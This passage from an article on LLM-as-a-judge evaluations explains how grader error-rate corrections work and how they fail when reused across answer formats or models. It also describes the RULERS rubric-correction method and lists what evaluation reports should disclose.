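*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction with a confidence interval that includes uncertainty from both the new transcripts and the human labels. For a free-text rate of 30%, the corrected rate is $(0.30 + 0.85 - 1)/0.75 = 20\%$. The correction removes a bias but makes the estimate less precise. With 200 new transcripts and the 200 labelled ones, the interval extends about 11 points either way, compared with about six for the uncorrected 30%.

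The correction also fails if the evaluator uses error rates measured in a different format. On new transcripts with the same true rate of 20%, the schema would again mark about 38% as met. Correcting this with the schema's own error rates gives $(0.38 + 0.75 - 1)/0.65 = 20\%$, but using the free-text error rates gives $(0.38 + 0.85 - 1)/0.75 \approx 31\%$. The mismatched correction increases the format effect from eight points to almost 11.

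Comparisons between models show that reused corrections can fail this badly. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had graders judge Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the grader, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and applying the same correction to both models put it 33.0 points behind. The grader was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen, so one set of error rates could not describe its judgments of both models. Fiedler did not test reuse across answer formats, but a format that changes the grader's error rates would also break the assumption that those rates stay the same.

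For rubrics with several score levels, RULERS fits a more elaborate correction. It first converts the human rubric into a checklist, which had 20 items in the published tests, and uses the same wording for every text. The grader marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and the software combines these marks into scores for qualities such as organisation. Hong and colleagues then used 200 texts with human scores to fit a ridge regression, which predicts the human score from the quality scores and other signals while keeping its coefficients small. They used the same texts to fit a mapping that matches predictions to human scores by rank. For example, a prediction higher than 70% of the others receives the human score at the 70th percentile. They fixed both the regression and the mapping before scoring new texts.

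The correction accounted for only part of RULERS's improvement. When GPT-4o-mini graded student essays, agreement with human scores was 0.458 with one overall score, 0.541 when the researchers corrected that score, and 0.708 with RULERS. Without the mapping by rank, RULERS reached 0.657. The method also needs enough human scores. On summaries, RULERS did worse than the corrected overall score with 50 labelled texts (0.281 against 0.362) and slightly better with 200 (0.398 against 0.366).

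This correction also depends on the format the grader used to produce the scores. Suppose a prediction of 0.60 corresponds to an essay grade of 4. If a new format raises every prediction by 0.10, an essay that would have received 0.50 now receives 0.60, and the fixed mapping gives it a 4. Hong and colleagues warn that a substantially different rubric format may require refitting the correction. They tested reordered and reworded rubrics, but not a change from structured answers to free text.

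### What an evaluation report should disclose

Fiedler recommends that evaluators say whether their scores are corrected, describe the labelled data and report the grader's error rates with confidence intervals. For a structured rubric, a report should disclose:

- the full request as the grader received it, including the field names, descriptions, order, permitted values and length limits;
- the grader's exact version and settings, and whether software enforced the format or the prompt only requested it;
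- the number of invalid first attempts for each model, with their causes, the retry rule and the range of results under extreme assumptions about missing verdicts;
- the share of "cannot tell" verdicts and how the evaluator scored them;
- the table of changed verdicts from any paired check, with the result of a repeat in the same format;
- the raw and corrected scores, the number of human labels, and the format in which the grader judged the labelled examples.

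Evaluators should also release the raw replies where this is safe, so that others can apply different rules to them. Amit Verma needed the original replies to show that the length limits had caused 18 of Sonnet's 28 failures.
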